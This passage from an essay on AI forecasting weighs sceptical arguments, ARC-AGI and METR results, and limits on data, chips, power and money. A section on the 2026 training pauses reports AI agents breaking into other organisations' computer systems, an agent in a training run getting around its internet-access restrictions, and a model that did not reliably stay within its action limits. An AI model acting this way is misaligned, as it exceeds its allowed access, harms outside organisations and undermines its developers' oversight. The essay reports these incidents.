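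The weak point in the proof is the phrase "every case". *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), a published reply, objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. The proof shows that no feasible method can learn every distribution that some small program could generate. Human behaviour is only one distribution, and its many regularities could make it easy to learn even though others are infeasible to learn. Similarly, many scheduling problems are NP-hard, yet software solves real instances of them every day.

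The reply adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern they pick up most readily. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language scholars, similarly qualifies the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every real learning method makes such assumptions, and children presumably do too.

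The reply seems right to me in substance, and the theorem also fits awkwardly with the evidence. It sets a very low standard, behaviour slightly better than chance, and language models easily meet it in written conversation, where a reply picked at random would almost never be appropriate. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that conversation is a small part of human cognition, but then the obstacle would have to lie in the remaining parts, and the theorem doesn't identify them.

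### Is hallucination inevitable?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no model can avoid this completely. Their proof uses diagonalisation. They number all possible models and questions, and define the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 would say, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 would say, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong, and a refinement of the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

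The proof is valid but has little bearing on the forecast. The correct answers are chosen so that each model gets some wrong, and "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it isn't the correct answer. The argument also applies to every computer program, and it would apply to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is more relevant to practice. It shows that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

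This applies to models that always answer. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is unsure. They blame its persistence partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose that each test state a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 75%, the deduction is three points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so it would do better to decline.

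AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, already penalises mistakes. Scores run from −100 to +100, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scored 54. That could mean 54% correct answers and no mistakes, or 77% correct and 23% wrong, so we can't tell from the score alone how often the model hallucinates. The score does show that even the best model is far from recalling facts completely and reliably. So are people, though a good professional usually has some idea of what she doesn't know.

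### Arguments from missing abilities

The best-known sceptics rely more on the mistakes models make than on proofs. They raise different objections, and each would take different evidence to refute.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only to examples that resemble their training data. In one demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it changed the final 1 to a 0, whereas a person would have guessed that the rule was to copy every digit.

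In March 2022, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus applied this to large models. He argued that deep learning suits tasks where rough results will do, and that reliable systems would need to combine it with symbols and explicit rules. Later that year he named five things that he expected AI to be unable to do by 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- do the same for a novel
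- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that software can check

He offered to concede if AI managed at least three of the five. That criterion is clearer than most in this debate, although a system could meet it and still be unreliable at other tasks.

Yann LeCun's main objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that lets people and animals predict the results of their actions. He thinks text contains too little information to build one. In a 2022 interview, he said that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but that this is so obvious nobody writes it down. He doubted that even a far larger language model would learn it. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

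LeCun has also argued that errors must accumulate in a language model's answer, because if each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that it stays correct shrinks exponentially with length. This is true if errors are independent and permanent, but reasoning models often correct their earlier mistakes, so errors aren't always permanent. His broader claim, that scaling language models won't produce human-level intelligence, would be wrong if a model trained mainly on text could plan in unfamiliar physical surroundings as well as a person.

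François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defined in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A model that has practised millions of similar problems may be very good at them but unable to handle a new kind. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that investment in them had set progress back by five to ten years. His tests could provide evidence against his view, because their tasks are new to the model and easy for people.

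Ilya Sutskever, who helped to bring about the era of scaling, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours but may have a worse career than one who practises for 100 hours and moves on. He was describing a missing idea rather than a fundamental limit, since he also expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

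Two related objections concern how models learn. The first is that they lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. Patel argued in 2025 that this is why models are hard to use as employees. A new colleague may be of little use at first but learns the job over six months, whereas a model starts each session with the same parameters. The second is that models have poor sample efficiency, so they need far more examples than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

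### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet's tests are a good case study because they target abilities that sceptics said scaling would not provide, and because people have taken them too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, says the tests are meant to measure the gap that remains before AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently.

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured squares on a grid. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, or to continue a pattern until it meets an obstacle. In a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University, people solved an average of 76% of the puzzles in the easier public set and 64% in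 the harder one.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but uses puzzles that need several rules at once, or rules that depend on context. In testing, people with no prior training solved every puzzle, although no one solved them all.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without prior knowledge.

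The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on efficiency. For each level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level, not 10%. Using fewer actions than the person earns no bonus. At launch, the model was compared with the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean a model failed half the games.

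### The scores so far

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports one model's results on all three versions of ARC-AGI, and earlier results show how quickly models improved on each version.

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview | 76%, or 88% with more compute | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | ARC Prize |
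| ARC-AGI-2 | Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

A model came close to solving the first version of ARC-AGI after about five years, the second after well under two years, and the third after about six months. Two models released soon after the third version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Those scores did not show a fundamental limit, since a later model came close to solving the same version within months.

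Astra has a second score, 99.9%. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the model's input.

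Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the Standard harness, which made it rely on its own notes, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Astra could evidently work out the games, but with the Standard harness it lost track of what it had learned.

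OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving its reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings if every customer can use them and the developer reports them clearly. He rules out harnesses built for the test, and an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why. The model scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

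Both of Astra's scores are therefore legitimate, but they measure different things. The 62.7% is comparable to other models' scores on the same harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had instead compared the 99.9% with that 7.8%. The 99.9% is more informative about what neural networks can do at all, because a limit that disappears when the model keeps its own reasoning is not a limit on neural networks.

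With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after models could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817. At most 110 of the 135 games are outside the public set, so the run cost at least $170 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

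### How much the ARC results prove

Developers may have trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and its lead over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

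Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same suspicion applies to Astra, which came out even later. Such practice would make the result weaker evidence of an ability to handle anything new, though still some evidence, since the hidden games differ from the practice ones.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its games are small and deterministic, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most situations at work.

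### Which objections have lost ground

Chollet's argument has been weakened the most. He designed three tests to show what scaled-up language models lacked, and models have nearly solved all of them. He can fairly reply that the successful models are not the ones he criticised, because they add reinforcement learning and long reasoning to pretraining. That reply defends his claim about pretraining alone, but it doesn't support a limit on neural networks. A stronger version of his argument is that researchers could still design new tests that untrained people pass and models fail. The gap is real if they can keep doing so, but the argument no longer holds if such tests become hard to design.

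LeCun's claim about world models now needs to be narrower. ARC Prize found that Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of rules, tracked objects and coordinates in its own shorthand, and planned several moves ahead. That is a world model in the ordinary sense, though of a very simple world. The ARC games don't test physical surroundings, which are far less tidy, so his claim about robots and everyday physics remains open.

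The objection that neural networks need more data than people still applies to their training, but not always to learning a new task afterward. Within a new game, Astra learned from fewer actions than most people, though it could do so only after training on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its efficiency within the game matters more for forecasting performance, since a developer pays for training once and can then run the model many times. The need for so much training data matters in fields where large amounts of data don't exist.

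The evidence for Marcus's and Sutskever's views is better. The Witness result is a small example of the weak generalisation that both describe, and the AA-Omniscience scores partly support Marcus on reliability. Neither result shows that the problem is permanent. However, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which would be hard to explain if models could only rearrange familiar examples.

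The objection about continual learning is the least tested of these. Astra rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning, but a game is short and the model's parameters never changed. A proper test would put a model and a new employee in the same job for several months and compare how much each improved.

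## Can data, chips, power and money keep growing?

Even if neural networks face no fundamental limit, progress could slow because developers run short of text, chips, electricity or money. None of these shortages has stopped the growth in compute so far, but the present pace looks hard to sustain much beyond 2030.

### How long fivefold growth can last

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the largest feasible training run at the end of the decade would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

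Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2025, about what Epoch AI has estimated for xAI's Grok 4. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would require a 400-fold increase. At fivefold annual growth, that would take about 3.7 years (log 400 / log 5), until early 2029. At the fourfold growth that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, it would take until late 2029.

Epoch AI also writes on its dashboard that these trends "appear set to continue through 2030". But five years of fivefold annual growth from mid-2025 would lead to a training run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations, eight times the 2024 estimate. That could still happen, because the estimate came with wide ranges. The last column below shows when fivefold annual growth would pass the bottom and top of each range.

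| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030, in operations (Epoch AI, 2024) | When fivefold growth passes the range |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2027 to 2029 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2028 to 2031 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2028 to 2033 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2030 to 2033 |

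The ranges describe what suppliers could provide by 2030. Supplies will be smaller before then, so a shortage could come somewhat earlier than the table suggests. After that, any forecast that relies on compute growing fivefold a year will hold only if supply is larger than Epoch AI expected or progress comes from another source.

### Data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This would happen sooner if developers kept training small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

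A rough calculation gives a similar date. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and Hoffmann's rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run on D tokens takes about 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3D², operations. A run on the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach that size around the end of 2027. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the stock.

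The calculation assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining. Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own training text, so the shortage may come later. Epoch AI also thought that images, video and audio could triple the available data.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text. Each further pass helped less, and after about 40 passes more repetition was worthless. Villalobos's figure of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for several passes, so repetition doesn't add to it.

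Developers can also train on text that AI systems write, known as synthetic data. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of models on the output of the one before. The models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. But they had little access to the original text, which real developers would keep. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the human text and added synthetic text to it, and their models didn't collapse.

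There is also some evidence that a model trained on synthetic data can outperform the model that generated the data. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, largely on synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. In both subjects, though, bad answers are fairly easy to identify and discard.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check needs even less human text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it trained this way without human-written solutions. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

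Yang Yue and colleagues questioned how much reinforcement learning adds in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when allowed one attempt, but the original pretrained models solved more problems when allowed many. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly taught models to find answers they could already reach. If that were true in general, progress would still depend on pretraining and its supply of text. But later and much larger models have solved open mathematical problems, which makes this doubtful, at least in mathematics.

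A shortage of text therefore looks likely to slow progress most in subjects where nobody can check answers cheaply, which include much professional work.

### Chips

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

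If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. A run that took 1% of the supply in mid-2025 would take about 13% in early 2029 and all of it by early 2032. Developers would run short of chips well before that, because they also need them to serve users and test ideas. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* estimates that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power. Unless chip production speeds up, the growth in training compute must eventually slow to about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 400-fold increase takes 6.5 years.

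Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains why supply could grow so much faster at first. Before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch quickly to designs for AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. But manufacturers can only switch existing factories to AI chips once, and then they have to build more.

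In 2024 Epoch AI expected that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. The largest known data centre today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At 40% of that speed, completing 2 × 10²⁹ operations in nine months would require about 10.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times Hyperion's planned capacity. To finish in early 2029, the run would have to start in mid-2028. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which means much of the construction would already have to be under way.

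### Power

Epoch AI thought in 2024 that power would probably run short first. It based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW), several times the demand of the largest aluminium smelters.

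Epoch AI expected single data centre sites to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. It also expected US data centres to have about 30 GW in total for AI. The best-supplied company might use 8 GW of that for one training run spread over many sites.

Total capacity has grown faster than that. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 GW. If that figure is worldwide and half of it is in the United States, the country already has about half of what Epoch AI expected there by 2030. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Single sites have further to grow. The largest are only now approaching 1 GW, while Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints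 by 2030*.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis covered technical feasibility but not whether people would accept the data centres. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Companies can build elsewhere, but finding new sites and connecting them to the grid takes time.

### Communication delays

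In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and combine their results before the next step can begin. The network's layers have to run in order and signals take time to travel, so each step has a minimum duration no matter how many chips share the work. If that minimum were one second, a nine-month run could fit at most about 24 million steps.

Developers can put more text into each training step, but beyond a certain batch size, each addition improves the model less. Larger models need more training text, so they will eventually need more steps than developers can run in the time available.

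Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of this limit, at least 3 × 10³⁰ operations, was higher than its central estimates for power and chips. A later Epoch AI paper suggests delays will start to matter sooner. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations become inefficient on the hardware of the time, because the chips spend longer moving data than doing arithmetic. The paper puts the hard limit at about 2 × 10³¹. If compute grew fivefold a year, runs would pass the first figure in late 2027 and the second in early 2032.

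Inefficiency would make training more expensive but wouldn't stop it. Faster connections between chips would raise both figures. Reinforcement learning should also be less affected than pretraining, because separate groups of chips can work on different attempts without constantly exchanging data.

### Money

Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. That fits its other findings that compute grows fivefold a year while a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. If costs kept rising at that pace, a $500 million run would become a $50 billion one in about 3.7 years.

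The largest technology companies could pay for that at their present level of spending. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025. Another 77% rise would bring it to almost $1.3 trillion in 2027, though that is an extrapolation, not a company plan. Landymore cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion for the data-centre buildout by 2028. The four companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 alone totals more than $1.1 trillion, though not all of it is for AI.

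It is harder to tell whether AI will earn enough to sustain this spending. If the equipment lasts five years, the $725 billion has to bring in $145 billion a year just to recover its cost, before electricity, staff or profit. Spending $725 billion every year for five years would raise the requirement to $725 billion a year. By comparison, citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. The data-centre owners receive only part of that money, but they also have other customers and use AI in their own advertising and search businesses.

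David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks that only AGI will justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees, and compares AI spending with the roughly $600 billion a year that the oil and gas industry spends. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 already exceeds that figure. Their revenue is growing quickly enough that Cahn may be wrong, but it doesn't yet support another hundredfold increase in training costs. Money could also disappear much faster than chips or power stations if investors lost confidence.

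### How far better algorithms could replace compute

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

The lowest estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. This estimate covers only pretraining. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks and got a figure of about sixfold a year. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements that developers make after pretraining.

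Aaron Scher's 2025 forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a capability an earlier model has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold each year. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it for the first time, partly because a small model can learn from a large model's answers. Scher's estimate helps predict how soon a capability will need little compute, but it probably overstates how far algorithmic progress could make up for a shortage of compute at the frontier.

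Suppose performance depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling of that product brings the same gain. The table shows how much of the present pace of improvement would remain if compute grew more slowly.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Pace if compute grows 2.5-fold instead of fivefold | Pace if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 74% | 41% |
| 6-fold | 80% | 53% |
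| 16-fold | 84% | 63% |
| 60-fold | 88% | 72% |

On any of these estimates, slower growth in compute would slow progress but not end it. But the table is probably too optimistic, because it treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and some methods help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the efficiency gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. If developers had stopped scaling, they would have gained much less from that switch.

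AI systems might speed up AI research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the evaluation organisation METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic.

### The AI100 panel's judgement

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its November 2026 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. But it concludes that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which are pushing developers towards reasoning and inference compute, according to the list of findings in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

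Constantin adds that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers compute for frontier models too expensive. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms and smaller models. It also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the economic benefits don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, arguing that compute, data, power and investment can all keep growing on trend until 2030. It gives a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

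The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The panel is right that public text is running short and that costs are rising steeply, but Epoch AI's measurements don't show that these pressures have slowed the growth in training compute yet. A shift to reasoning doesn't avoid the need for chips and power, since longer reasoning uses more of both. The panel doesn't predict a standstill, and writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

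### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also choose to slow training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

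On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set on its actions in internal tests.

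The resulting gap in releases was short and came from a decision rather than a technical limit. By December OpenAI had released GPT 6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. Two weeks makes little difference when compute doubles every five months, but if compute stopped growing for a year, it would be at a fifth of the level the trend implied.

A longer, coordinated slowdown is now under discussion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using perplexity to help coordinate one. Perplexity converts a model's loss into the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same loss, about seven for Chinchilla. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models (models after pretraining alone) has changed over time. If developers also published perplexity for unreleased models, outsiders could see whether pretraining was still improving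 while releases were on hold.

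## Is AI progress steady, slowing or speeding up?

Growth in compute matters to the forecast only if it keeps producing better models. The best measurements suggest that progress sped up in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared, and has continued at roughly that rate since. Most of these measurements come from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026, because the best-known test had few tasks left that models couldn't do.

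### How METR measures a time horizon

Models soon master most AI tests, and scores on an old test aren't comparable with scores on the harder test that replaces it. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR got around this by rating every task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

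METR estimates it in four steps:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person took one hour and another took four, the task would count as two hours long.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and other tools.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
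4. METR finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% and plots it against the model's release date.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of succeeding on every task of that length. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

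### The horizons so far

The first five rows below come from January, when METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons using 228 tasks, up from 170. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last row comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
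|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

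In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to about 20%, so the January figures for the later models are probably a little too high.

The horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. The table below gives METR's three figures and the four-month figure MIT Technology Review gave in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The last column shows how long Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon would be after a year at each rate.

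| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | 320 minutes after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | About 90 hours |
| MIT Technology Review | About 4 months | 8-fold | 43 hours |

METR's three figures can all be right because they average over different periods. The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, which suggests that progress sped up. But the doubling time also depends on the tasks used. On METR's older set, it was 109 days since 2024 instead of 89. Every figure in the last column is above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable, so the January suite can't show which of these trends held through 2026.

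Human time is also an uneven scale for measuring difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it does over most of the range but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

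Leading models crossed this easy stretch mostly in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The scale may therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it, because the horizon also rose from 1 hour to 12 between February 2025 and February 2026, well above the easy stretch. It doubled about every three months in that period. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the horizon would have doubled about every five months, faster than the long-run trend.

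### Why Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have a two-minute limit

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, but the same curve can give a rough estimate of how long a task a model can do more reliably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that on METR's original suite, the model had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

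The 50% horizon is 289 minutes and the 80% horizon is 27 minutes, about 3.4 halvings shorter. The odds of success rise from even to 4 to 1 between them, so each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by about 1.5. At that rate, reaching a 95% success rate, or odds of 19 to 1, would take about 7.3 halvings from 289 minutes, which puts the 95% horizon at just under 2 minutes. By the same method, the 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds.

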